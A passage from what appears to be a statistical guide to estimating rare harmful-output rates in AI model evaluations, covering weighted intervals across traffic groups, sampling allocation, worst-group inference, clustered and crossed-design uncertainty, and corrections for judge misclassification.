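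The problem is modest here because A is well sampled. If the evaluator had drawn only 300 outputs from A, again without a failure, neither interval would change, although the evaluator would know far less about A, which makes up 70% of the traffic. A true rate of 0.3% in A would produce no failures in 41% of such tests. With B and C at their estimated rates, the overall rate would then be 0.485%, above both intervals.

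### Intervals for weighted sums of rare counts

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare cancer rates between populations with different age distributions. They weight each age group's rate by that group's share of a standard population and add the results, but some age groups have few cases or none. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, proposed an interval for this weighted sum that treats each count as a Poisson variable.

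Let k_g be the number of failures in group g and u_g = w_g/n_g, the amount by which one more failure in the group would raise the overall estimate. The estimate and its estimated variance are

y = Σ_g u_g k_g and v = Σ_g u_g² k_g

For a single Poisson count k, the exact lower limit is a quantile of a gamma distribution with mean and variance k, and the upper limit is a quantile of one with mean and variance k + 1. The gamma family describes positive, right-skewed quantities. Fay and Feuer carry this over to the weighted sum:

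- The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v.
- The upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with mean y + u_max and variance v + u_max², where u_max is the largest u_g.

The upper limit therefore allows for one extra failure in the group where it would count most, which is how an empty group enters the calculation.

In the example, one more failure adds 0.023 points if it is in A and 0.025 points if it is in B or C. The weights are almost equal because the evaluator sampled the groups nearly in proportion to traffic. The sum then behaves like a single count of 11, and the interval runs from 0.137% to 0.492%. With only 300 outputs from A, a failure there would add 0.23 points, and the upper limit rises to 1.10%:

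| Method | A: 0 failures in 3,000 | A: 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.115% to 0.435% | 0.115% to 0.435% |
| Bootstrap within groups | 0.125% to 0.450% | 0.125% to 0.450% |
| Fay-Feuer | 0.137% to 0.492% | 0.137% to 1.10% |
| Combined exact limits | 0.081% to 0.80% | 0.081% to 1.80% |

Fay and Feuer give a real example of the same kind, the rate of Down syndrome among fifth and later children born in Michigan between 1950 and 1964, adjusted for the mother's age. There were 740 cases, but none among the 327 children of mothers under 20, an age group with a very large weight. One case there would have raised the adjusted rate from 75.5 to 110.2 per 100,000. An analytic approximation to the bootstrap gave an interval from 68.4 to 84.6, while the gamma interval ran from 67.7 to 188.3. In 10,000 simulated data sets, with a plausible nonzero rate for the youngest mothers, the approximate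 bootstrap's upper limit was too low 16% of the time, against an intended 2.5%. The gamma upper limit was never too low, which suggests the gamma interval is wider than it needs to be.

Several variants of the method give narrower intervals. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, compared them on simulated and US county death rates. One variant, due to Tiwari, replaces the largest u_g with an average over the groups. Its intervals were narrower and almost always kept their coverage when the weights were similar, but often fell short when the weights varied widely. Among the 207 counties with 10 to 19 deaths of Black residents and uneven weights, it reached 95% coverage in 155, while the original method reached it in all 207. In the example with 300 outputs from A, Tiwari's variant would lower the upper limit from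 1.10% to 0.74%. But if A's true rate were 0.7%, the overall rate would be about 0.77%, above that limit, and A would still show no failures 12% of the time, so the original method seems preferable despite its wider interval.

The Fay-Feuer interval is conjectured, but not proven, to always have at least its nominal coverage, as Talih and colleagues note. Every simulation so far supports the conjecture. The interval also assumes Poisson counts, which is harmless for rare failures. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) uses the same Poisson approximation to extend the method to weighted survey proportions.

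### Exact bounds

An evaluator who wants a guarantee can combine exact intervals for the three groups, each with an error probability of 5%/3. By the *Bonferroni* argument, the chance that at least one interval misses its group's true rate is at most the sum of the three error probabilities, so all three hold together with 95% confidence. If they all hold, the overall rate must lie between the weighted sum of the lower limits and the weighted sum of the upper limits. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that this *projection* works for any function of the group rates, even one chosen after seeing the data.

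The guarantee makes the combined interval wider. In the main example it is twice as wide as the Fay-Feuer interval, because its upper limit is calculated as if all three groups had produced unusually few harmful outputs for their true rates. The one-sided 95% upper bounds are 0.73% for the combined method and 0.46% for Fay-Feuer.

A recent proof guarantees coverage under a different sampling scheme. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) gives a fast way to compute Gaffke's interval, which extends Clopper-Pearson to outcomes with several known values. In this scheme, the evaluator draws every prompt independently from one pool, with probability s_g of getting group g. A harmless output scores 0, and a failure in group g scores w_g/s_g. The average score then estimates the overall rate, and Gaffke's interval covers that rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size. If the 4,200 prompts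 had come from such a pool, with s_g equal to the actual sample shares, the interval would be 0.137% to 0.492%, the same as Fay and Feuer's to three decimals. The two agree because Gaffke's upper limit also adds one imaginary observation at the largest possible value. The guarantee does not apply when group sizes are fixed in advance, because the scores then don't all have the same mean.

### What to redraw, and uncertain weights

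Hesterberg's rule is to resample the data the way they were sampled. If the evaluator fixed the group sizes, that means redrawing within each group. If the prompts were drawn at random from traffic and the group sizes came out by chance, it means redrawing from the whole pool and letting the group sizes vary.

Redrawing the pool also captures a source of error that the formulas so far have ignored. Traffic shares are usually estimates. If they come from a random sample of T requests, independent of the test outputs, the variance of the overall rate gains a term:

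Σ_g w_g (μ_g − μ)² / T

Estimating the groups' shares of traffic adds more uncertainty to the overall rate when the groups' failure rates differ more. If all groups fail equally often, errors in the shares have no effect. In the example, estimating the shares from 1,000 requests raises the standard error from 0.082 to 0.086 points, and estimating them from 200 raises it to 0.102. A bootstrap can include this uncertainty by also redrawing the traffic sample and recomputing the weights each time. When the test prompts are themselves the traffic sample, T (the number of requests used to estimate the shares) is 4,200 and the extra term is under 3% of the variance, so this bootstrap nearly agrees with one that keeps the weights fixed.

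The pool's raw failure rate differs greatly from the overall rate in traffic when an evaluator deliberately oversamples risky groups and then forgets to apply the weights. With 1,400 outputs from each group, the raw rate would be about 1.4%, five times the overall rate.

None of this accounts for a change in how people use the model. If C's share doubled to 10% and A's fell by 5 percentage points, the overall rate would rise from 0.275% to 0.475%, and resampling old traffic would not show the increase.

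### Where to spend the outputs

With a fixed budget of N outputs, the evaluator can choose the n_g to minimise the stratified variance. Write σ_g² for μ_g(1 − μ_g). One more output from group g reduces the variance by about w_g²σ_g²/n_g². At the best allocation this saving must be the same in every group, or it would pay to move an output from one to another. Hence

n_g = N × w_g σ_g / Σ_h w_h σ_h

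This is *Neyman allocation*. For rare failures, σ_g is close to the square root of μ_g, so a group that fails a hundred times as often gets ten times as many outputs relative to its share of traffic.

The formula requires the rates that the evaluation is meant to find. Using the estimates from the example assigns 2,447 outputs to B, 1,753 to C and none to A. The predicted standard error falls to 0.036 points, less than half the original, but only because the calculation treats A, which is 70% of the traffic, as perfectly safe. If A's rate is set to its upper bound of 0.1%, the allocation becomes 2,038 for A, 1,259 for B and 903 for C. At those rates the standard error would be 0.070 points, compared with 0.091 for the original allocation. Most of this useful gain comes from testing C more heavily.

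A common fix for pilots that find no failures is to add a pseudo-count. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes audits that begin with ten model outputs from each group and estimate the pilot rate as (k_g + ½)/(10 + 1), so no group's estimated variance can be zero. This prevents the absurd allocation but adds no information about the groups. Even C, which fails 4% of the time, would show no failures in two pilots out of three. If the pilots find no failures in any of the three groups, every group gets the same estimated rate of 4.5%, and the rule samples in proportion to traffic. Adaptive methods such as *TS-Neyman* (2026) keep revising the allocation as results arrive, using a posterior distribution so that groups with uncertain rates still get sampled.

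The measured gains on language models are moderate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small Qwen model's uncertainty to sort questions from a knowledge test into groups and estimate how much a larger Qwen model's answers would vary in each. Its allocation reduced the mean squared error by about 16% compared with uniform sampling, while allocating equally or by group size reduced it by about 9%. Wrong answers on such a test are common, so these figures are weak evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand outputs.

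Neyman allocation is also designed to estimate the overall rate. It assigns very few outputs to a language with 0.1% of traffic, however dangerous the model is in that language.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

The natural estimate of the worst group's rate is the largest of the group estimates. It is too high on average, because a group's estimate can be high through a high true rate or through bad luck, and picking the largest favours both. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives this from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is convex, so its average over noisy estimates is at least the maximum of their averages.

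The three groups in the example hardly show the effect, since C's failure rate is far above B's. But suppose C consists of ten languages with 20 outputs each, and each language has a true failure rate of 4%. The language with the most failures will have 2.3 on average, an estimated rate of 11.6%. Exact intervals don't prevent the error either. With four or more failures, a language's nominal 95% Clopper-Pearson interval lies entirely above 4%. This happens 0.7% of the time for a language chosen in advance and 7.2% of the time for the worst of the ten.

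The corrections differ in whether they address μ_max, the true rate of the worst group, or the true rate of the group that looks worst in the sample, which can be lower than μ_max but not higher. A claim that no group exceeds some limit concerns μ_max, whereas a developer deciding whether to retrain the model on the language that looks worst needs that language's true rate.

### The bootstrap of a maximum

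Resampling outputs within each group and taking the largest group rate each time does not give a valid confidence interval for μ_max when groups are tied for the highest rate, and more data doesn't fix this.

The reason is easiest to see when the groups have the same true rate μ and enough failures for the normal approximation to hold. A percentile interval contains μ if between 2.5% and 97.5% of the redrawn maxima are at or below μ. A redrawn maximum is below μ only if every group's redrawn rate is, so the share of maxima below μ is the product of the groups' individual shares. Each group's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so with one group the interval contains μ 95% of the time. With several groups, the product tends to be small, and the interval too often lies entirely above μ. Its coverage is 88% with two tied groups, 71% with three and about 0.5% with ten.

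In effect, the bootstrap adds the upward bias twice. The observed maximum is already too high, and the resampled maxima are higher still because each is again the largest of several estimates, all of which include the original noise.

Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved that when the underlying estimates are asymptotically normal, the standard bootstrap is consistent for a function of them exactly where the function is differentiable. It is therefore consistent for the weighted sum, which is differentiable everywhere, but not for the maximum of two means when they are equal, because the maximum is not differentiable there. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a gap that is small compared with the standard errors causes much the same problem in a given sample.

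One repair is to redraw fewer outputs than the data contain. Another is to test first whether the leading groups are tied and use a different distribution if they seem to be. Both require choosing a setting that theory does not determine, and Berman and colleagues found in simulations that the results depend heavily on this choice. They prefer a likelihood method that needs less tuning and had close to nominal coverage across their simulations.

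### Simultaneous intervals

The Bonferroni intervals used for the overall rate also account for selecting the worst-looking group from the data. If every group's interval contains its true rate, so does the interval for whichever group looks worst. For group C, the ordinary exact interval is 1.7% to 7.7%, and the Bonferroni interval for three groups is 1.4% to 8.6%, which is a fifth wider. With normal approximations, Bonferroni intervals are 22% wider than ordinary ones for three groups, 43% wider for ten and 78% wider for a hundred.

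Correcting for the number of groups has a larger effect on upper bounds for groups without failures. The rule of three's 3/n_g becomes 4.1/n_g for three groups, 5.3/n_g for ten and 7.6/n_g for a hundred. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on medical AI, makes so many claims at once that it allows each only about a 0.004% chance of being wrong. Its upper bound for a subgroup with no errors in 42 cases is therefore 21.6%, compared with 6.9% without the correction.

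An evaluator who needs only an upper bound on μ_max can skip the correction and report the largest of the groups' ordinary one-sided 95% upper bounds. The truly worst group's bound is at least μ_max with 95% probability, and the largest bound is at least as high, so it covers μ_max at least 95% of the time. In the example, the largest bound is 7.1%. The correction is still necessary for a lower limit and for declaring particular groups safe.

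The drawback of this shortcut is that the bound is high when groups are small. If C were ten languages with 20 outputs each, the bound would be 13.9% even with no failures in any language, and three failures in a single language would raise it to 34%.

### Inference on winners

Simultaneous intervals allow for any group having the highest observed rate, so they are wider than necessary when one group is clearly ahead. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) estimate the true rate of the group that looks worst, and base the size of the correction on how far its observed rate is above the others.

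Their *conditional* interval accounts for the fact that C is under discussion only because its estimate exceeded B's. Given that it did, C's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below at B's estimate. The interval contains every rate for C under which the observed 4% would not be extreme in that truncated distribution. The ordinary normal interval for C is 1.3% to 6.7%, and the conditional one is 1.1% to 6.7%, under 4% wider. But if B's estimate had been 3.5%, the conditional interval would stretch from about −10% to 6.4%, because any low true rate would tend to produce an estimate just above the cutoff, so such an estimate gives very little information about how low the rate is.

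The *hybrid* interval limits this damage. It applies the conditional method within a simultaneous interval that has 99.5% coverage, so it can never be longer than that interval. However, its coverage holds on average over whichever group is selected, not separately for each group that could be selected.

The authors' applications show both extremes. One concerns an American job-training programme tested at 13 sites, where a single site had much the best results. In simulations based on the trial, ordinary 95% intervals for the winning site had coverage below 82%. In the actual data, however, the winner's lead was so large that the conditional and hybrid intervals were within about 4% of the ordinary length, while the simultaneous interval was 47% longer. The other application picks the most promising neighbourhoods in each of 50 US areas, with many close competitors. The ordinary intervals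 were 1.13 percentile points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46. (Partial pooling, which pulls noisy group estimates towards a common mean, did not fully remove the bias there, and its coverage ranged from 1% to just over 80%.)

Zrnic and Fithian reach a similar result with their "zoom" correction, which divides the permitted error among the groups that could plausibly have won and nearly ignores the rest. Its intervals are as wide as full simultaneous intervals when all groups are tied and narrow to the ordinary width when one stands out. The correction doesn't need the estimates to be normal or independent. More recently, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the selection. This gives up some accuracy in picking the winner, but they report shorter intervals than existing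 methods.

Inference on winners relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when failures are rare. A group with no failures has an estimated standard error of zero, so the method treats its rate as known. Berman and colleagues tested the hybrid interval on yes-or-no outcomes with base rates of 10% and above, and found coverage below the nominal level in small samples. Nobody seems to have tested it at the rates typical of harmful outputs, where eight failures would be a high count.

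The evaluator can avoid this difficulty by using the first round only to choose the group, then sampling new outputs from that group and computing an ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval from those alone. Andrews and colleagues object to splitting a fixed data set this way, because choosing with only half the data leads to worse choices. In their job-training simulations, the chosen site's true effect fell by about a quarter. An evaluator with more prompts from the group can generate new outputs instead of splitting the first round. If 1,000 new prompts from C gave 40 failures, the interval would be 2.9% to 5.4%, with no correction needed for having picked C. It would not rule out a higher rate in another group that happened to have few failures in the first round.

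## Outputs and prompts that are not independent

The binomial intervals above treat every output as an independent trial, which is misleading when outputs share something that affects their risk. Outputs from the same prompt share its failure probability. Prompts from the same template, website or author, like Angell and colleagues' rewordings of the same requests, also tend to fail together. In both cases the estimated failure rate is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent outputs.

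### The design effect

Take n independently drawn prompts with m outputs each. A single output has variance μ(1 − μ). Two outputs to the same prompt have covariance Var(p_i), because p_i is all they share. Their correlation is therefore

ρ = Var(p_i) / [μ(1 − μ)]

The sum of the m outputs to one prompt contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is μ(1 − μ) × m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Adding up the n prompts and dividing by (nm)² gives

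Var(μ̂) = [μ(1 − μ) / (nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for nm independent outputs. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance. The design effect is 1 in the even population, where ρ is 0, and m in the concentrated population, where ρ is 1.

Suppose an evaluator samples 50 outputs for each of 200 prompts, and the correlation ρ between outputs from the same prompt is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and 10,000 / 15.7 ≈ 637, so the 10,000 outputs give about as much information as 640 independent ones. If 1% of them are failures, the interval that ignores the dependence runs from 0.8% to 1.2%, and the correct one runs from 0.2% to 1.8%. Doubling the number of prompts would double the effective sample size, but doubling the outputs per prompt would raise it only to 651, and no number of outputs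 per prompt could raise it above n/ρ = 200/0.3 ≈ 667.

Even a small correlation matters when there are many outputs per prompt. With ρ = 0.01 and 1,000 outputs per prompt, the design effect is 11. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) make the same point in *Cluster-Robust Inference* about economic data, where the design effect is called the Moulton factor.

Dependence between outputs also affects the rule of three. If the 10,000 outputs contain no failures, applying the rule to outputs gives an upper bound of 0.03%. Using the effective number of 637 raises the bound to 0.47%, but that number depends on ρ, which an evaluator cannot estimate from data without failures. An evaluator who knows nothing about ρ has to count prompts instead, which gives a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%.

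### The clustered standard error

A *cluster* is a set of outputs that may depend on one another, such as all outputs to one prompt or to all prompts from one template. The method assumes that different clusters are independent. With N outputs in total, it has four steps:

1. Compute the failure rate μ̂ over all N outputs.
2. Subtract μ̂ from every output, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up these differences within each cluster c. Call the sum R_c.
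4. Square each R_c, add the squares, take the square root and divide by N.

SE = √( Σ_c R_c² ) / N

If failures in a cluster tend to occur together, the differences have the same sign and R_c is large, whereas the differences mostly cancel if failures are independent. The formula doesn't require an estimate of ρ, and the correlation may vary from cluster to cluster. When each cluster is one prompt with m outputs, the result is the prompt-level standard error given earlier, apart from a factor of √((n − 1)/n). When several prompts share a template, the evaluator should cluster by template. This also accounts for correlation between outputs that share a prompt, as long as no prompt belongs to more than one template.

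Miller brought this practice to language-model evaluation from the social sciences. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem, so the 2,500 questions provide as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. Miller concluded that Meta's reading-comprehension intervals for Llama 3, which ignored clustering, were probably too narrow.

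### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap version redraws whole clusters, keeping every output in each, just as the prompt-level bootstrap redraws whole prompts. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does this for repeated outputs and for questions about a shared passage.

*Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) derives the variance given by six ways of redrawing clustered data. For the mean of G equal-sized clusters, redrawing whole clusters gives (G − 1)/G times the correct variance. Redrawing only within clusters, or ignoring them, can give a variance that is far too small. Redrawing clusters and then outputs within them causes the double counting mentioned earlier, which adds about 4% to the variance in the example with 200 prompts but nearly doubles it when prompts don't differ in risk.

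### Counting sources as well as problems

How much sources matter in practice is the subject of a November 2026 study by Qiu, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template, and had a small Qwen model answer every problem 64 times. Each simulated evaluation contained 100 problems and 16 answers to each, but the number of templates varied. The table gives the standard deviation of the score over 1,000 draws, and the coverage of nominal 95% intervals:

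| Templates × problems | Standard deviation (points) | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals had almost the same width in every row, while the true spread more than tripled. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74, so using ten problems per template instead of five would lower the standard deviation by only 2%.

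Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, using public results for 129 AI systems. The typical correlation within a repository was much lower, about 0.04. Even so, when Qiu drew 40 tasks from a few repositories, the bootstrap that redraws repositories had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one, because redrawing a single repository always gives the same data.

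Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data and multiply the ordinary interval's width by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per source. Estimating ρ from 15 separate maths questions raised coverage on the concentrated designs to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, using the results of ten other systems raised coverage to 94% or 95%, even with one repository. Evaluators can also use the same data before an evaluation to predict how much concentration will widen the spread. On GSM-Symbolic, the simple formula predicted that going from 100 templates to ten would widen the spread 2.77-fold, but it widened 3.52-fold in the test data. Accounting for the limited supply of templates, a large share of which the 100-template design uses, raised the prediction to 3.49-fold.

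The remedy worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. In safety testing, this corresponds to the chance that a prompt produces at least one harmful output in 16, which evaluators often want to know. Qiu also kept only the SWE-bench systems that solved between 10% and 90% of tasks, so the results provide little evidence about events that happen once in a thousand outputs. ρ also differed about tenfold between systems, so a value from an older model could be badly wrong for a new one whose safety training has fixed all but one jailbreak template.

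The way data are split can also make the correction look better than it is. Qiu first separated the templates used to estimate ρ from those used for testing, but templates at different difficulty levels came from the same original questions. Splitting by original question lowered the coverage for 16 attempts, although having fewer questions to estimate ρ may explain part of the drop.

### Few, unequal or concentrated clusters

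The clustered standard error is reliable only with many clusters, because each cluster contributes one squared sum to the variance estimate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered benchmarks and found that clustered intervals, like ordinary ones, had too little coverage on small datasets. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters had coverage close to its nominal level, but the simulated data came from the same model that the interval assumed.

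A common correction replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of clusters. The multiplier is 2.26 for ten clusters, 2.78 for five and 12.7 for two.

When clusters differ in size, the design effect becomes 1 + (ν − 1)ρ, where ν is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by N. In the example with 10,000 outputs and ρ = 0.3, suppose one of the 200 clusters supplies half the outputs and the others share the rest equally. Then ν is about 2,500 and the effective number of outputs falls from 637 to 13. The ordinary clustered formula tends to underestimate this loss, because a dominant cluster pulls μ̂ towards its own rate, which makes its own R_c too small.

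If h is the cluster's share of all outputs, R_c shrinks by a factor of 1 − h. The CV3 correction divides R_c by 1 − h before squaring, and CV2 divides it by the square root of 1 − h. With equal clusters, both reduce to multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1). MacKinnon and colleagues report that CV3 usually gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious. But the underlying theory does not hold if one cluster keeps a fixed share of the data however large the sample grows, and no rescaling fixes that.

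For harmful outputs, the likeliest trouble is that all the failures fall in one or two clusters. Suppose that two of the 200 prompts fail in all 50 outputs and the others never do. There are 100 failures, which sounds like plenty, but only two independent events:

| Method | Nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Outputs treated as independent | 0.80% to 1.20% |
| Clustered standard error | −0.38% to 2.38% |
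| Cluster bootstrap | 0 to 2.5% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0 to 2.2% |
| Gaffke's interval, one score per prompt | 0.12% to 3.57% |

If 3% of prompts in the population always fail, an evaluation of this size includes two or fewer of them 6% of the time. That is more than twice the 2.5% error rate a 95% interval should have on that side, and in those cases every upper limit in the table except Gaffke's is too low. CV2, CV3 and the t distribution barely help because there are 200 clusters of equal size. Gaffke's interval, described above for weighted sums, works here because each prompt's p̂_i is an independent score between 0 and 1. In this example it is the same as the Clopper-Pearson interval for two failures in 200 trials.

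### The wild cluster bootstrap

Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed the *wild cluster bootstrap* in 2008 for regressions with few clusters. It keeps every cluster and randomises the signs of the deviations. To test whether the overall failure rate could be some value μ₀, the evaluator follows these steps:

1. Compute t, the difference μ̂ − μ₀ divided by the clustered standard error.
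2. Subtract μ₀ from every output. Toss a coin for each cluster, and on tails reverse the sign of all its differences.
3. Add μ₀ back and recompute t from the altered data.
4. Repeat many times, and reject μ₀ if fewer than 5% of the new values are at least as far from zero as the original.

The 95% interval consists of every μ₀ that the test does not reject at the 5% level. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend this version as a routine check on clustered regressions. It still needs more than five clusters. Five clusters allow 32 patterns of signs, and two of them, the original and the one with every sign flipped, always give a t as large in absolute value as the original. The share of patterns that do so can therefore never fall below 2/32, or 6.25%, so the test cannot reject any μ₀ and the interval contains every possible rate.

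Rare failures violate the method's assumption that deviations are roughly symmetric. With μ₀ = 1%, a prompt that always fails lies 99 percentage points above the mean. Reversing the sign of that deviation gives a failure rate of −98%, but a real prompt can lie at most one point below the mean. This is why the method gives the lowest upper limit of the clustered methods in the table, despite its good record in economics. The method also applies only to regressions, which include averages and differences between averages but not an upper quantile or the worst group's rate.

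### Prompts crossed with judges or models

Sometimes no division into independent clusters exists. Suppose five judges each label the same 200 outputs, one per prompt. Two labels may share a prompt or a judge, so clustering by prompt ignores what a strict judge does to all 200 labels, and clustering by judge ignores the prompts. Statisticians call such a design *crossed*. A simple model treats each label as the overall mean plus a prompt effect, a judge effect and a remainder, with variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E². For R prompts and J judges, both drawn at random, the variance of the average label is

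σ_A²/R + σ_B²/J + σ_E²/(RJ)

Suppose prompts account for 60% of the variance of a single label, judges for 2% and everything else for 38%. With only five judges, differences between them produce 54% of the variance of the average label. A bootstrap that redraws individual labels gives a standard error that is 63% too small. Redrawing prompts with all their labels still gives one that is a third too small. This analysis covers disagreement between judges but not errors they all share.

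The *pigeonhole bootstrap* resamples prompts and judges separately, then uses the labels that the sampled judges gave the sampled prompts. Its standard error here is within about 1% of the true value, but only because two errors cancel. It understates the judges' contribution to the variance by a fifth, because there are only five judges, and overstates the remainder by a factor of about 2.6. In a large table where neither prompts nor judges differ, its variance is three times the true variance.

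McCullagh proved that no simple bootstrap can avoid such errors entirely. The natural unbiased estimate of the variance adds a term for prompts to a term for judges, then subtracts a term for the remaining variation because the first two terms both include it. The subtraction can make the estimate negative, which a bootstrap variance can never be because it is an average of squares. McCullagh showed that every consistent estimate built from squares and products of the data must sometimes be negative, which rules out any scheme that resamples the data by rules fixed in advance.

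In practice the pigeonhole bootstrap is often good enough. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied it for incomplete tables such as Netflix film ratings, where a typical rating shares its film with about 56,000 others. Treating those ratings as independent would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of roughly 56,000. The pigeonhole variance is only slightly too large, unless the remainder dominates. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proved the method valid in large samples for means and smooth functions of the data. This is compatible with McCullagh's result, since in his own calculations the pigeonhole variance becomes accurate in large tables when prompts or judges really differ. For designs with more than two factors, such as prompts, judges and models, *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) uses random weights instead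 of redrawing and gets nearly the right variance unless the data are extremely unbalanced.

The plug-in alternative is two-way clustering. It adds the variance clustered by prompt to the variance clustered by judge, then subtracts the variance computed with each label as its own cluster. The result can be negative. Leaving out the subtraction avoids this, and MacKinnon and colleagues note that doing so is valid under some assumptions. Neither version solves the problem of having only five judges.

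Comparing two particular models on the same prompts is easier because the models are fixed rather than sampled. Miller advises subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and computing the clustered standard error of the differences. This cancels any risk that a prompt poses equally to both models. In Miller's example, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no output noise, this method halves the variance of the difference compared with treating the two sets of results as independent.

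## Errors of the judge that labels outputs

The sections above treat the judge's labels as correct. When failures are rare, nearly all outputs are harmless, so even a judge with a small error rate can wrongly label more outputs as failures than there are real failures. In this section, a *true failure* is an output that careful human labellers would call a failure, and a *flagged* output is one that a model judge calls a failure.

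### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Suppose 0.1% of outputs are true failures. The judge flags 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and also flags 0.5% of harmless outputs (its *false-positive rate*). Among 100,000 outputs, each to a different prompt, it flags about 90 of the 100 true failures and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. The observed rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate, and the plug-in 95% interval runs from 0.54% to 0.64%. The bootstrap gives nearly the same interval because it resamples the judge's labels, errors included. A million outputs would narrow the interval to between 0.57% and 0.60%, which still excludes the true rate.

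This judge labels 99.5% of outputs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.26. Even a high agreement score does not rule out false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons based on raw judge scores. With ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when several standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. With yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa made false findings rarer but did not eliminate them.

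### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let r be the share of outputs that the judge flags, s its sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Flagged outputs are either true failures that the judge caught or harmless outputs that it mislabelled, so

r = sμ + f(1 − μ)

Solving for μ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

μ̂ = (r̂ − f̂) / (ŝ − f̂)

In the example this is (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, the true rate. But the evaluator has to estimate s and f from a *calibration sample*, a set of outputs labelled by both humans and the judge. Suppose it contains H₁ true failures and H₀ harmless outputs. The delta method needs the slope of μ̂ with respect to each of the three estimates. The slopes are 1/(s − f) for r̂, −(1 − μ)/(s − f) for f̂ and −μ/(s − f) for ŝ. Squaring each slope, multiplying by the binomial variance of its estimate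 and adding up gives

Var(μ̂) ≈ [ r(1 − r)/N + (1 − μ)² f(1 − f)/H₀ + μ² s(1 − s)/H₁ ] / (s − f)²

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this variance for model judges. (If several outputs share a prompt, a clustered variance has to replace the first term.)

When failures are rare, almost all the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate comes from estimating the judge's false-positive rate, f̂. With 2,000 harmless outputs and 50 true failures for calibration, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.25% to 0.45%. Error in f̂ accounts for 98% of the variance, so judging more outputs barely narrows the interval. Error in the judge's estimated sensitivity has little effect, because the slope of the estimate with respect to sensitivity is proportional to the failure rate μ, which is small.

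Raising the lower limit to zero would take about 33,000 human-labelled harmless outputs. Humans could get the same standard error without the judge by labelling 3,800 random outputs. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate has a lower variance than human labels alone only within a certain range of true rates. For this judge, with unlimited judged outputs, that range is roughly 0.7% to 89%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven model judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough to give a lower variance than human labels alone at any true rate.

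### Negative estimates

The corrected estimate is negative whenever f̂ exceeds r̂. With 2,000 harmless calibration outputs, this takes 12 or more false positives, which happens about 30% of the time. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* describes an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive, and the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a normal interval would run from −4.9% to 9.7%.

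Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1. This does not reduce coverage, because the true rate cannot lie outside that range. But cutting off the estimate itself makes it too high on average, because this removes the low errors and leaves the high ones. A reported estimate of zero also suggests that the model never fails, when the evaluator knows only that there were no more flagged outputs than expected from false positives alone. An interval wholly below zero is worth reporting unchanged, because it suggests that the calibration sample does not match the outputs under test.

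### Calibration samples with few errors or few failures

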